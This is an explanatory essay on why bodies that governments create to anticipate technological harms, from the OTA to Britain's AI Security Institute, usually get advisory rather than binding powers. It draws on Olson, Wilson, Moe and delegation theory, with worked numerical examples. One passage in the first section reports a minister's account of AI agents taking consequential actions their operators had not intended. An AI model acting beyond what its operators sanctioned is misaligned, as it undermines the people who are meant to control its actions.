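# Why anticipatory bodies tend to receive advisory rather than binding powers

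## What anticipatory bodies are and what powers they can hold

Governments set up public bodies to deal with the dangers of new technology, and they give those bodies very different powers. *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office for the U.S. Congress. The OTA could study a technology and report its probable effects to a congressional committee, but a company that disliked the report could carry on as before. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines, can keep a new drug off the market by refusing to approve it. Section 505(a) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Congress, *P.L. 75–717*, 1938), in its current form, forbids anyone to put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approval in effect.

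The OTA was an anticipatory body, a public institution that one or more governments create mainly to deal with a harm that has not yet happened on a large scale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the world's governments, is another, as are the AI safety institutes, government technical bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. The definition deliberately leaves out powers. If it required them to be advisory, the claim that anticipatory bodies mostly advise would be true by definition.

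Bodies are anticipatory to different degrees, because most of them were created after some earlier harm. Congress told the OTA to identify "existing or probable impacts of technology", so part of its work concerned effects that people already felt. AI bodies have become less purely anticipatory within three years. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, when severe harm from frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) was mostly a forecast. In September 2026 the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament of several cases that summer in which AI agents took consequential actions that their operators had not intended (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself had all reported such cases. None was a disaster with many victims, but any power that Parliament grants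 now will partly be a response to events. For each body, then, it matters how much of the harm had already occurred when lawmakers settled its powers, which can be years after its founding.

### Five steps of power

The powers that lawmakers can give such a body fall roughly into five steps, from the weakest to the strongest.

1. Study and publish. The body gathers evidence and reports on it, and nobody has to act on the report.
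2. Test by consent and recommend. The body examines products or sites that their owners choose to open to it, and proposes changes.
3. Recommend, with a duty to comply or explain. Whoever receives the recommendation must follow it or give public reasons for not following it.
4. Compel information and access. The body can demand documents, testimony, entry or incident reports, but it cannot forbid the activity.
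5. Make rules, license, stop and penalise.

Steps 1 to 3 are advisory powers. Nobody has a legal duty to follow the body's recommendations, although at step 3 somebody has a legal duty to respond to them. Step 4 covers information powers and step 5 covers binding powers. Many bodies hold powers from several steps, and it usually makes sense to place a body at the highest step it can use against the people whose activity creates the danger.

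The OTA arguably belongs on step 1 because of the job it did, despite its formal powers. Congress barred it from running its own laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities. Its findings were to be a factor in Congress's consideration of legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Yet the OTA's governing board, whose voting members were six senators and six representatives, could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, and executive departments had to supply information when the office asked. Taken literally, these powers would put the OTA on step 4. But the subpoena power belonged to sitting legislators, not to the analysts they employed, and the office's basic function was to give Congress "early indications" of what a technology might do.

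Britain's AI Security Institute is on step 2. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists the lack of regulatory powers as one of the defining features of the British, American and Japanese institutes. The British institute can test a model before release only if the developer provides it. In September 2026, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the White House asked the leading AI companies to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, but the institute had no legal power to demand it.

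Two months later the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the institute "is not a regulator". It added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments of a model's safety differ. Guaranteeing access and disclosure would take step 4 powers, and acting over a company's objection would take step 5 powers. By then, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), published in October, ministers had tabled a clause that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their platforms. Such a law would put the British state on at least step 4, whether or not the institute held the power.

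The clearest anticipatory example of step 3 is the Climate Change Committee, which advises the British government on carbon budgets, the legal limits on the country's emissions over five-year periods. The committee cannot set a budget itself, but the UK Parliament's *Climate Change Act 2008* requires a minister to take its advice into account before proposing one. A minister who sets a different level from the one the committee recommended must publish the reasons.

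American transport has a similar duty. When the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* gives the Secretary 90 days to reply in writing. The Secretary must state whether the department will adopt all of the recommendation, part of it or none, and must give detailed reasons for any refusal. The NTSB then puts the reply in a public database. (The board's investigators can also inspect and test what they need to, so as an institution it reaches step 4; its recommendations carry only the duty of step 3.)

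The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), an agency of about 40 people that investigates chemical accidents, is a purer case of step 4. The CSB says it issues no fines or citations and has no regulatory responsibility. It can subpoena information, and a federal appeals court affirmed that this authority extends to potential future risks, according to EHS Daily Advisor's *CSB's Subpoena Power Extends to Potential Chemical Releases*. A chemical company therefore has to answer the board's questions but doesn't have to make the changes it recommends to a plant.

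The FDA is on step 5. Its control continues after a drug goes on sale, since the government can withdraw an approval if it first gives notice and an opportunity for a hearing, according to a court opinion on Leagle, a case-law site.

### Authority, discretion and influence

The five steps measure authority, which is what the law allows a body to do. People often confuse authority with discretion, which is the body's freedom to decide when and how to use its authority, and with influence, which is how much others change their conduct because of the body.

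A body can have much authority but limited discretion, or the reverse. The FDA can take a medicine off the market, but the law requires it to give notice and offer a hearing first. The British clause on AI companies covers inspection and testing, a lesser power than banning, but Smith describes the discretion it would give ministers as very broad. The OTA had little authority, and its director could start a study only in consultation with the board of legislators. Lawmakers who distrust an agency can withhold a power or grant it with procedural limits, and a count of the agency's powers would miss those limits.

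Influence depends even less on authority. The NTSB cannot give orders to airlines or manufacturers, but according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, recipients have carried out 82% of its more than 13,000 closed recommendations. The board calculates this figure itself and excludes recommendations that are still open, and investigators who want a good record may recommend only what they expect recipients to accept. Even a much lower figure would still suggest that organisations do not simply ignore advice.

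The board's influence weakens where changes are expensive or awkward. After a military helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB issued 50 recommendations, nearly three dozen of them to the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An FAA spokesperson told The Air Current, a trade publication, that the agency had fully addressed seven of them and planned to deal with more than half by the end of 2027. The FAA has to explain its response to the recommendations, but the publication found some of its written replies vague about what would happen next. Six months after the final report, Jennifer Homendy complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026) that the country was "no closer today" to closing many of the safety gaps.

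Binding powers do not guarantee influence either. In January 2024 a panel came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight because four bolts had been missing since the aircraft left the factory. The NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to train and supervise its workers, and named the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause. The FAA had the authority to enforce Boeing's compliance, but it had missed repeated faults in how Boeing documented the removal of parts.

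Advisers can also gain influence from powers that others hold. Araujo and colleagues suggest that the AI safety institutes probably found it easier to negotiate access to models because they were part of government, and companies that refused could expect stronger enforcement later. The Climate Change Committee advises a Parliament that can make its advice law. In June 2026, Parliament set the seventh carbon budget, a cut of about 87% from 1990 levels for the years 2038 to 2042. The Committee's *Response to Parliament passing the Seventh Carbon Budget into law* notes that the level was in line with its advice. The Committee explains that once a budget is law, the government has to prepare policies to meet it.

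### The claim and its possible explanations

The claim that anticipatory bodies tend to receive advisory powers is a claim about authority, and it consists of two statements that evidence can test separately:

- Bodies that governments found before a disaster cluster on steps 1 to 3.
- Bodies that governments found after a disaster more often reach step 5.

The claim that most bodies founded before a disaster are advisory and the claim that they are advisory more often than bodies founded after one can each be true without the other. If most new public bodies of any kind start out as advisers, the first claim will be true, but disasters may have nothing to do with it. Only comparing the two groups shows whether timing matters. The comparison has to use each body's powers at its founding and record later additions separately. Otherwise, an adviser that gained the power to fine after an accident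 will look like a regulator that existed before it.

Four explanations for the pattern recur:

- Companies that would bear the cost of a rule organise against it, while the people it would protect do not yet know that they need protecting.
- Voters do not reward politicians for a disaster that never happens.
- Before the harm occurs, nobody really knows what a rule should require.
- States are reluctant to let any outside body bind them.

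Each explanation has some support on its face. Araujo and colleagues observe that doing without regulatory powers "minimized political complexities" for the AI institutes, which fits the explanation from organised opposition, although they say it also spared the institutes a bureaucratic burden. Homendy, introducing the NTSB's annual report, wrote that the board measures success "in what does not occur", which makes its impact difficult to quantify, and voters would have the same difficulty. As for ignorance, Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, wrote that there was not yet a way to conduct the evaluations of AI systems that governments needed, so a legislature could hardly have required companies to pass them. The reluctance of states applies mainly to international bodies such as the IPCC.

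These explanations can all be true, but they lead to different expectations. If ignorance is the main obstacle, a body's powers should grow as knowledge improves, with or without an accident. If the obstacle is opposition or inattentive voters, powers should increase sharply after a visible disaster, even if experts learned nothing new from it. And if states mainly fear being bound, international bodies should be weaker than national ones that deal with the same danger.

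The claim would be wrong if binding powers turned out to be common among anticipatory bodies, for example if a dozen in a sample of thirty had them. At least one does, though a single exception does not refute the claim. The European Union's AI Office can request information from companies that provide AI models and can apply sanctions, as Variengien and Martinet point out, and the EU set it up before any AI catastrophe.

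Evidence against the other half of the claim would be a long list of bodies that governments founded after disasters and that still only advise. Crashes and chemical explosions were long familiar when Congress created the NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board. Neither body writes safety rules for industry, but both work alongside regulators that do. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because it thought investigators had to be independent of every other agency to do their work properly. The boards' lack of binding powers reflects this division of labour, so it is weak evidence of what Congress was willing to impose on airlines or chemical plants. The two boards count against the claim only if each body is scored alone, without the other powers the government holds over the same industry.

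The claim would also fail if the difference between the two groups disappeared when researchers compared bodies from the same country, period and industry. The difference would then be due to something other than timing, such as a legislature's general willingness to regulate.

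## What theories of agency design predict before a disaster

Political scientists have long studied two of the four explanations, organised opposition and ignorance. Interest-group theories predict that a body founded before a disaster will be weak. Theories based on legislators' ignorance seem to predict that it will be strong, because an uncertain legislature has more reason to leave decisions to experts. Most of this work is about the US Congress. It applies less well to a country like Britain, where a government with a parliamentary majority can usually pass the bills it wants.

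### Why opponents organise more easily than beneficiaries

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained that when a group wins a law that benefits all its members, those who did nothing benefit as much as those who did the work, so each member has a reason to leave the work to others. The temptation is strongest in a large group whose members each gain a little, and weakest in a small group with large stakes, where one member may gain enough to pay for the whole campaign.

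If a safety rule would cost five companies $100 million each and be worth $20 to each of 50 million people, its benefits would total $1 billion and its costs $500 million. A company that could block it with $5 million of lobbying would come out $95 million ahead, even if the other four contributed nothing. No citizen would sensibly spend more than $20 to support the rule, and one person's $20 would make no difference, so Congress would hear mainly from the companies.

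The imbalance grows when the harm lies in the future. *Legislating for the Future* (Gould and Van Loo, 2025) examines laws against financial crises as a guide to other future risks, including those from AI. Companies pay for such laws at once, while the benefit may arrive decades later and is hard to trace. A ban on lead paint visibly removes lead paint, but nobody can show exactly how much the chance of a crash fell because of extra bank supervision, so legislators have little to claim credit for at the next election.

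Gould and Van Loo's main example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. The act put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under closer supervision. In 2018, after a large lobbying campaign by mid-sized banks, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank both backed the change, and both failed in 2023, partly because of low capital reserves and a lack of oversight. Gould and Van Loo concede that the lobbying is difficult to link directly to the vote.

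The political scientist James Q. Wilson turned Olson's point into a typology in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). As DeLong (1982) explains in *Models of Regulation*, a review of the book, Wilson expected a policy's politics to depend on whether its costs and benefits fall on a few identifiable groups or on the population at large. The examples here come from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

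| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated** | Interest group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Costs diffuse** | Client politics (rivers and harbours) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

Rules against a future industrial disaster usually belong in the top right-hand cell. Wilson wrote that "it may seem astonishing that regulatory legislation of this sort is ever passed". It passes when a political entrepreneur, such as a legislator or a campaigner, rouses people who were not paying attention, which is much easier in a crisis. Gould and Van Loo, drawing on the political scientist Douglas Arnold, similarly hold that the issue must be salient, or able to become so, and that Congress must have skilled leaders who will champion inattentive citizens. They think financial regulation rarely meets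 these conditions except after a crisis.

Wilson believed, however, that industry can lose. Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson* describes entrepreneurial politics as an unexpectedly powerful force in the United States between 1966 and 1994. On Wilson's account, a disaster therefore helps to create an agency with binding powers but is not strictly necessary, since a good enough campaigner might succeed without one.

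DeLong also records an objection from another reviewer, the law professor Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. This problem is worst before a disaster, when a company may not know whether a licensing system would ruin it or keep its competitors out. Gould and Van Loo note that firms sometimes support rules that give them an advantage over other kinds of firms. Opposition then depends on what companies expect a rule to do to them, and an industry divided about that may resist weakly.

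### How opponents shape an agency they cannot prevent

Even a majority that wants an agency may need votes from legislators who prefer a weaker one. Most bills in the US Senate need the support of 60 of its 100 members to reach a final vote. Dodd-Frank passed by 60 to 39, with only three Republicans in favour. Gould and Van Loo point out that one changed vote would have defeated it, even after a financial crisis and with an unusually large Democratic majority. The sixtieth senator was a pivotal legislator, a member whose vote decides whether a bill passes and who can therefore ask for concessions.

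The thesis of political scientist Terry Moe's "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989), as quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes, is that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." Opponents who cannot stop an agency help design it, and they ask for divided authority, slow procedures and many chances for outsiders to intervene. One of Moe's cases is the US system for workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 let the Labor Department set and enforce standards, but Congress put the research in an institute that belonged to another department and gave appeals against penalties to an independent commission.

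The agency's supporters also burden it by writing its duties in great detail, because they may lose the next election and do not want their opponents to inherit a flexible organisation. Moe concluded that legislators knowingly give agencies "cumbersome, complicated, technically inappropriate structures", in a passage that the political scientists Epstein and O'Halloran quote in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (1999). Moe was writing about agencies that did receive binding powers. A natural inference from his argument is that if opponents can win such concessions when Congress is determined to regulate, they should be able to win more when no disaster has forced Congress to act, and that the largest concession short of having no body at all is a body that can only advise.

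McCubbins, Noll and Weingast offered a different account of the same procedures in "Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control" (1987). They start from the premise that an agency can drift from what the legislature intended. For example, on a scale of strictness from 0 to 10, the House of Representatives might prefer 3, the Senate 5 and the president 8, and they might compromise on a law that aims at 5. If the agency then sets policy at 8, the president can veto any bill the House and Senate pass to reverse it. A later agency head who prefers 3 could loosen the rules to match, and the House would block any bill to tighten them. Unless Congress can override a veto, any policy between 3 and 8 is safe from reversal.

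Legislators who foresee this will try to settle the agency's behaviour in advance. They can decide whom it must consult, what evidence it needs, who has to prove what and who can challenge its decisions. For future harms, the burden of proof probably matters most. The maker of a new medicine has to make its case to the FDA. An agency that had to prove a product dangerous before acting could have the same penalties and hardly ever use them, because proof of danger is scarcest before anyone has been harmed.

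Procedures also help legislators monitor an agency with little effort. Epstein and O'Halloran describe McCubbins and Schwartz's distinction between "police patrol" oversight, in which Congress looks for problems itself, and "fire alarm" oversight, in which it waits for affected groups to complain. Fire alarm oversight works well when both sides are organised. Before a disaster, the companies can complain that the agency is too strict, but the future victims do not know that it is too lenient, so Congress will hear mostly from the companies.

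*Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tests the idea that procedures reliably protect the people a law is meant to help. It examines how the agency that ran Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, consulted the public about a new way of paying doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to the doctors the reform was supposed to benefit. This counts against McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's argument, but it fits Wilson's expectation that people who face a concentrated loss will make themselves heard. The evidence comes from a single reform, and the article acknowledges that Congress may have influenced the agency by other means.

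### An illustration with a pivotal legislator

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these pressures could produce an advisory body before a disaster and a binding one afterwards. A pivotal legislator expects to suffer 100 units of blame if a disaster happens. A binding agency would halve the risk but do the legislator 5 units of political harm through angry companies and lost donations. An advisory body would cut the risk by only 5% but do only 0.05 units of harm.

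If *p* is the probability of disaster as the legislator perceives it, the expected gains over doing nothing are:

- binding agency: 0.5 × 100*p* − 5 = 50*p* − 5
- advisory body: 0.05 × 100*p* − 0.05 = 5*p* − 0.05

| Perceived probability of disaster | Binding agency | Advisory body | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −4 | +0.05 | Advisory |
| 11% | +0.5 | +0.5 | Indifferent |
| 20% | +5 | +0.95 | Binding |

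The two expressions are equal at 11%, above which the legislator prefers a binding agency to an advisory body. Below 1%, the legislator prefers no body at all. Between 10% and 11%, the legislator would choose a binding agency over nothing but prefers an advisory body, so the public gets a weaker agency than it would if the advisory option did not exist.

The legislator in this example is neither ignorant nor corrupt. At 2%, the binding agency prevents one disaster in a hundred, which spares the legislator 1 unit of blame against a loss of 5. If the public valued that prevention much more than the legislator valued avoiding the blame, the legislator's rational choice of an advisory body could be bad for the country. The gap between the legislator's interests and the country's would be wider if voters punished disasters only mildly or gave no credit for preventing them.

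A disaster can also change the legislator's choice without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. Suppose the perceived probability stays at 2%, but the disaster discredits the industry and weakens its ability to punish legislators. The binding agency is now worth 1 minus the political penalty for creating it, and the advisory body is still worth 0.05, so the legislator prefers the binding agency once the penalty falls below 0.95. The penalty was originally 5, so it must fall by more than 81%, and halving the industry's power would not be enough.

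Real disasters probably raise the perceived probability and lower the political cost together, so each change can be smaller. If the probability rises from 2% to 4% and the political cost falls from 5 to 1.5, the binding agency is worth 0.5 and the advisory body 0.15. Neither change alone would have made the binding agency the better choice. A disaster could also increase the blame the legislator expects for the next one. With the original costs and a probability of 2%, that blame would have to rise from 100 to more than 550.

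Among other things, the calculation leaves out that a legislator who ignored an advisory body's public warning could face more blame than one who never received a warning. That would make the advisory option less safe for legislators than it appears here. A pivotal legislator might also trade a vote on the agency for something unrelated. The exact thresholds don't apply to any real bill, but the two routes from advice to binding powers require different tactics. Convincing evidence could be enough to raise the perceived risk, whereas lowering resistance requires weakening or splitting the industry.

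### Why uncertainty can lead to more discretion

The competing theory begins with delegation, in which a legislature transfers decision-making authority to an agency. In the classic model, as Foster and Warren summarise it in *From classical to progressive liberalism*, a politician gives discretion to a bureaucrat who knows things about the effects of policy that the politician does not.

In a simplified textbook model of delegation, a policy's outcome depends on the policy itself and on a random shock, such as an unforeseen property of a new technology. The legislature's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome it wanted and the one it got. If it writes the rule itself without knowing the shock, its average loss equals the shock's variance, *V*. If it delegates to an agency that can observe the shock, the agency will offset the shock but aim for the outcome the agency prefers.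 When the two preferences are a distance *b* apart, the legislature loses *b*², so it should delegate when *V* is greater than *b*².

Suppose *b* is 2, so that delegation gives the legislature a loss of 4. The legislature should write the rule itself if the variance is 1 and delegate if it is 9. In the model, more uncertainty leads to more discretion, whether or not a disaster has occurred.

The conclusion depends on the agency knowing more than the legislature. If the agency can resolve only a fraction *k* of the uncertainty, the condition becomes *kV* > *b*². If the variance is 9 and the agency can resolve a fifth of it, *kV* is 1.8 and the legislature should keep the decision. This weakens the argument for delegation in a new field where experts know little more than anyone else, which some people take as a reason to wait before regulating at all.

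Epstein and O'Halloran built the best-known empirical test of this approach, which they also set out in their book *Delegating Powers* (1999). They compare Congress to a company deciding whether to make a part or buy it. Congress can work out the details of a policy in its committees, which takes time and expertise and invites members to trade favours. Or it can delegate the details and risk the agency doing something other than what Congress wants. Epstein and O'Halloran predict that legislators seeking reelection will choose whatever mixture does them the least political harm.

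Tax policy stays in Congress because members can use it to give valuable breaks to particular industries. Airline safety goes to an agency because it needs technical expertise, and because legislators get little credit when planes land safely but face intense scrutiny when one does not. Passengers are also numerous and unorganised while the airlines are few and active, which puts airline safety in Wilson's entrepreneurial cell. Wilson thought that combination might keep a safety law from ever passing, but Epstein and O'Halloran, who ask who should fill in a law's details, see it as a reason to delegate. They add that failures in airline safety are easy to detect, which makes the agency easy to supervise. Legislators have no such record of failures to help them supervise a body that guards against a disaster that has never happened.

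To test the theory, they coded 257 major US laws from 1947 to 1992, using the summaries in *Congressional Quarterly*, a publication that reports on Congress. For each law they calculated the share of major provisions that gave discretion to the executive branch, *r*. They then checked whether the law contained any of 14 kinds of constraint, including time limits, spending limits, public hearings, reporting requirements and rights of appeal. Their measure of discretion was:

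*d* = *r* − *r* × (kinds of constraint present ÷ 14)

A law with 40 major provisions, 10 of which delegated authority, would have an *r* of 0.25. If it also contained 7 of the 14 kinds of constraint, its discretion score would be 0.125.

The average law delegated authority in 28% of its provisions and had a discretion score of 0.18. Twenty-five laws delegated no authority, and only nine scored above 0.5. Congress gave the executive less discretion when the president's party did not control both chambers, by about 4 percentage points on average. It gave more when the committee responsible for a bill differed from the rest of its party in its policy views, and when the policy area was complicated. The three factors had roughly similar influence. Average discretion fell over the period, mainly because Congress attached more constraints to the authority it delegated.

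These results support the informational theory, but the measure of complexity is indirect. Epstein and O'Halloran mostly counted how many hearings each committee held, assuming that committees hold more when they need more information. As a check, they used the breadth of each committee's responsibilities, which gave similar results. But committees also hold hearings because a subject is controversial or popular. Complexity also differs from uncertainty about a disaster, since a subject like taxation can be complicated even when nobody doubts that it exists.

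The score also measures an agency's discretion, not its authority. The Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969, which banned cigarette advertising on television, scored zero because Congress imposed the ban itself. At the other end of the scale, the Health Research Facilities Amendments of 1965 scored 0.93. An agency that is free to decide how to spend research money can score very high without having authority over any company. Epstein and O'Halloran's data therefore cannot directly show that uncertain legislators give agencies the power to inspect, forbid or fine.

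### Whether the two theories fit together

One way to reconcile the theories is to separate the decision whether to regulate from the decision how much to delegate. Uncertainty may make it harder to assemble a majority for regulation, but if legislators decide to regulate, uncertainty then gives them a reason to leave the details to an agency.

Suppose the binding agency in the invented example, which halves the risk, has discretion to adapt its rules. Congress could instead pass a law that fixes the rules in advance. Because Congress guesses badly under uncertainty, the fixed rules cut the risk by only 20%, at the same political cost of 5. At a perceived probability of 2%, discretion is worth −4 and fixed rules −4.6. Discretion is better, but both values are negative, so the legislator chooses the advisory body. At 20%, discretion is worth +5 and fixed rules −1, so the legislator creates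 an agency with broad discretion. Uncertainty favours discretion in both cases but affects the law only in the second.

Several findings are consistent with this account. Epstein and O'Halloran sampled only laws that had passed, so their results describe only the second decision. *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?* finds that more than 99% of major laws from 1947 to 2016 delegate some authority to federal agencies. Epstein and O'Halloran's figure is lower, probably because they relied on summaries, while the later study searched the laws' full texts and agencies' regulatory activity. If nearly every major law delegates, the harder step is getting a law passed.

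Uncertainty plausibly makes that step harder. Gould and Van Loo list four things that legislators may not know about a future threat: how likely it is, how bad it would be, whether a policy would reduce it, and whether the policy would create new risks elsewhere. Opponents can base an argument on any of these. A crisis at least shows that the harm can happen. Gould and Van Loo cite the law professor Roberta Romano, who found that financial laws passed after crises contain significantly more regulation than other financial laws. They also cite Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge, who found that the idea of crisis-driven lawmaking fits securities laws better than banking laws.

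Conti-Brown and Feinstein, in *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), take a more hopeful view of Congress and describe much experimentation with financial laws. Gould and Van Loo reply that some of their cases involved deregulation or spending, and that others date from periods when Congress worked quite differently. The reply has some merit, because a law that deregulates an industry or spends money does not face the same opposition as a law that imposes costs on a few large firms.

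But uncertainty could also help a majority to form. Epstein and O'Halloran discuss critics who argue that legislators delegate to shift blame to agencies and avoid hard choices. Members who disagree about what a rule should require might still agree on a vague mandate, each hoping to influence the agency later. Callander and Krehbiel (2014), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, give a more public-spirited reason for delegating. The effects of a fixed law change as the world changes, and a legislature that needs a large majority to act cannot easily update it. Giving an agency discretion reduces this problem. Legislators who expect a technology to change quickly, and expect to be deadlocked when it does, would have reason to create a flexible agency early.

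Rodrigues (2017), in *Dictation and Delegation in Securities Regulation*, offers another reason agencies might gain discretion after a crisis. In good times, an organised industry persuades Congress to write deregulatory rules itself and leave the agency little discretion. After a crisis, the industry knows that some legislation is inevitable, so it tries to move as many decisions as possible to the agency, where it can regroup and delay until public pressure fades. On this account, broad discretion after a disaster is partly a success for the industry and has little to do with uncertainty.

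The two-stage account is plausible but unproven, because rival accounts also fit the laws that passed. A proper test would also need to examine the bills that failed.

### What would tell the theories apart

For such a test, researchers would collect proposals to regulate different hazards, including those that never became law, and rate how uncertain legislators were about each hazard at the time. If the two-stage account is right, greater uncertainty should make bills less likely to pass but increase the discretion in those that do. If legislators mainly use agencies to avoid blame, greater uncertainty should increase both the chance of passage and the discretion. The researchers would have to code binding powers separately from discretion, or they would again mistake generous research programmes for strong agencies.

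Olson's and Wilson's theories predict that agencies will receive binding powers before a disaster mainly where the people who would pay for the rules are numerous, badly organised or divided among themselves. The informational theory predicts that who pays matters much less than how far the agency's knowledge exceeds the legislature's. To test Olson's and Wilson's theories, researchers could compare hazards that are about equally uncertain but whose rules different groups would pay for.

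Successive drafts of a bill can help test Moe's argument that opponents weaken agencies. If he is right, sponsors should remove powers from the text as they bargain for the last few votes. If the first draft is purely advisory, the sponsors may never have wanted more, though they may also have left out binding powers they knew would not pass. Procedures that favour the sponsors' own supporters and stay in the bill from the first draft onward would fit McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's argument better.

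A rise in perceived risk and a fall in industry resistance are the hardest explanations to separate, because a disaster usually brings both. A scientific warning or a near miss can raise the perceived risk while leaving the industry as strong as before. A fraud scandal discredits a company without revealing anything about the chance of an explosion at its plants. If legislators tightened safety rules after the fraud but ignored the near miss, the fall in resistance would be the better explanation. Later changes to the law are also informative, but harder to interpret. Congress loosened Dodd-Frank eight years after passing it, which could mean that the banks had recovered their influence or that legislators had stopped worrying about another crash.

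## The Collingridge dilemma as an argument for advising first

Legislators who give a new body only advisory powers can defend the choice on public-spirited grounds by arguing that nobody yet knows what to require, so it is better to study the technology first and regulate later. This defence draws on a problem that the British historian of science David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still change it easily but knows too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the other half of the dilemma, that once the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

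One of the book's cases is energy planning, where planners who fear a shortage assume that demand will grow strongly and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, so the forecast comes true and seems to justify the next round of building. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle". Because planners define a mistake as failing to meet the forecast demand, energy efficiency or smaller local plants look riskier. By the time anyone can see that the forecasts were partly self-fulfilling, the power stations exist and people rely on them.

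The dilemma makes both early and late control difficult, so it does not by itself favour either. To get from it to an argument for advising first, one needs four premises:

- Early rules rest on ignorance.
- Bad rules are costly and hard to undo.
- An advisory body can produce the missing knowledge.
- Lawmakers can add powers in time once they have that knowledge.

The last of these fits poorly with the dilemma, because Collingridge warned that control becomes harder as a technology spreads. Anyone who cites him to support advising first has to explain why the technology in question will be an exception.

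### How much is unknown at the start

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, compared the dilemma with about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. He found that a new technology often does harm in a familiar way. A new production process may burn fuel or release a pollutant whose effects scientists already understand, so regulators can predict them before the first factory opens. Most of the big successes in Parson's review involved familiar harms like these.

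The hardest cases were those in which the harm arose in a new way. Industry was already using chlorofluorocarbons on a large scale when the chemists Molina and Rowland found in the 1970s that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. An adviser who had studied the gases twenty years earlier would probably have had nothing to report.

Governments began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s, and ignorance is a poor explanation for the delay. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, note that people have recognised lead as a nerve poison since Roman times. When American officials and experts met for a day in 1925 to discuss adding it to petrol, many of the experts warned of the likely effects on health. They couldn't have said how much damage a given exposure would do, but they knew that lead was the substance to worry about.

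AI supports the premise better than lead does. Parson lists it among the technologies whose single name covers many different activities, so that a rule for "AI" in general could burden harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. That is a good reason to avoid broad early rules, but a weaker reason to avoid a narrow rule about a danger people already understand, such as the theft of a company's most capable model.

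### Whether bad rules are permanent

Early rules can do damage. Parson thinks the controls on nuclear power may include too much precaution, some of it expensive or ineffective. He also cites an estimate that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 Americans in 2010, and a United Nations estimate projecting about 4,000 cancer deaths from the Chernobyl disaster over many years. If excessive safety rules kept coal plants running in place of reactors, the rules led to deaths. Parson does not make that argument, but it follows from his figures, and supporters of early regulation can easily overlook this kind of harm.

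Whether a bad rule lasts depends partly on how lawmakers write it. Congress loosened the Dodd-Frank Act within eight years, but gridlock can keep a fixed law in place long after circumstances change. Lawmakers can reduce that danger by setting an expiry date or by letting an agency adjust the details. When knowledge is poor and waiting is dangerous, Parson recommends controls that an agency can tighten, loosen or redirect as it learns. He concedes that this would move some authority from elected legislators to technical experts.

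### What waiting is worth

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. An example with invented numbers shows when waiting is worth it. A technology has a 0.3 probability of being harmful, and uncontrolled harm would cost 100. A rule that prevents the harm costs 8 in the first period and 12 in the second. At the end of the first period, everyone learns whether the technology is harmful. If lawmakers wait until then, they are too late to prevent a share *L* of the harm.

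The expected costs are:

- permanent rule from the start: 8 + 12 = 20
- waiting, and regulating only if the harm is confirmed: 0.3 × 12 + 0.3 × 100*L* = 3.6 + 30*L*
- temporary rule that lapses if the technology proves safe: 8 + 0.3 × 12 = 11.6

| Share of harm locked in (*L*) | Waiting | Temporary rule | Permanent rule | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 11.6 | 20 | Waiting |
| 0.4 | 15.6 | 11.6 | 20 | Temporary rule |
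| 0.7 | 24.6 | 11.6 | 20 | Temporary rule |

Waiting beats the permanent rule when *L* is below about 0.55, but it beats the temporary rule only when *L* is below about 0.27. Between those figures, the temporary rule is better than waiting, so comparing waiting only with a permanent rule leads to the wrong choice. Like waiting, the temporary rule has option value. It saves 12 compared with the permanent rule in the 70% of cases in which the technology turns out to be safe, or 8.4 on average.

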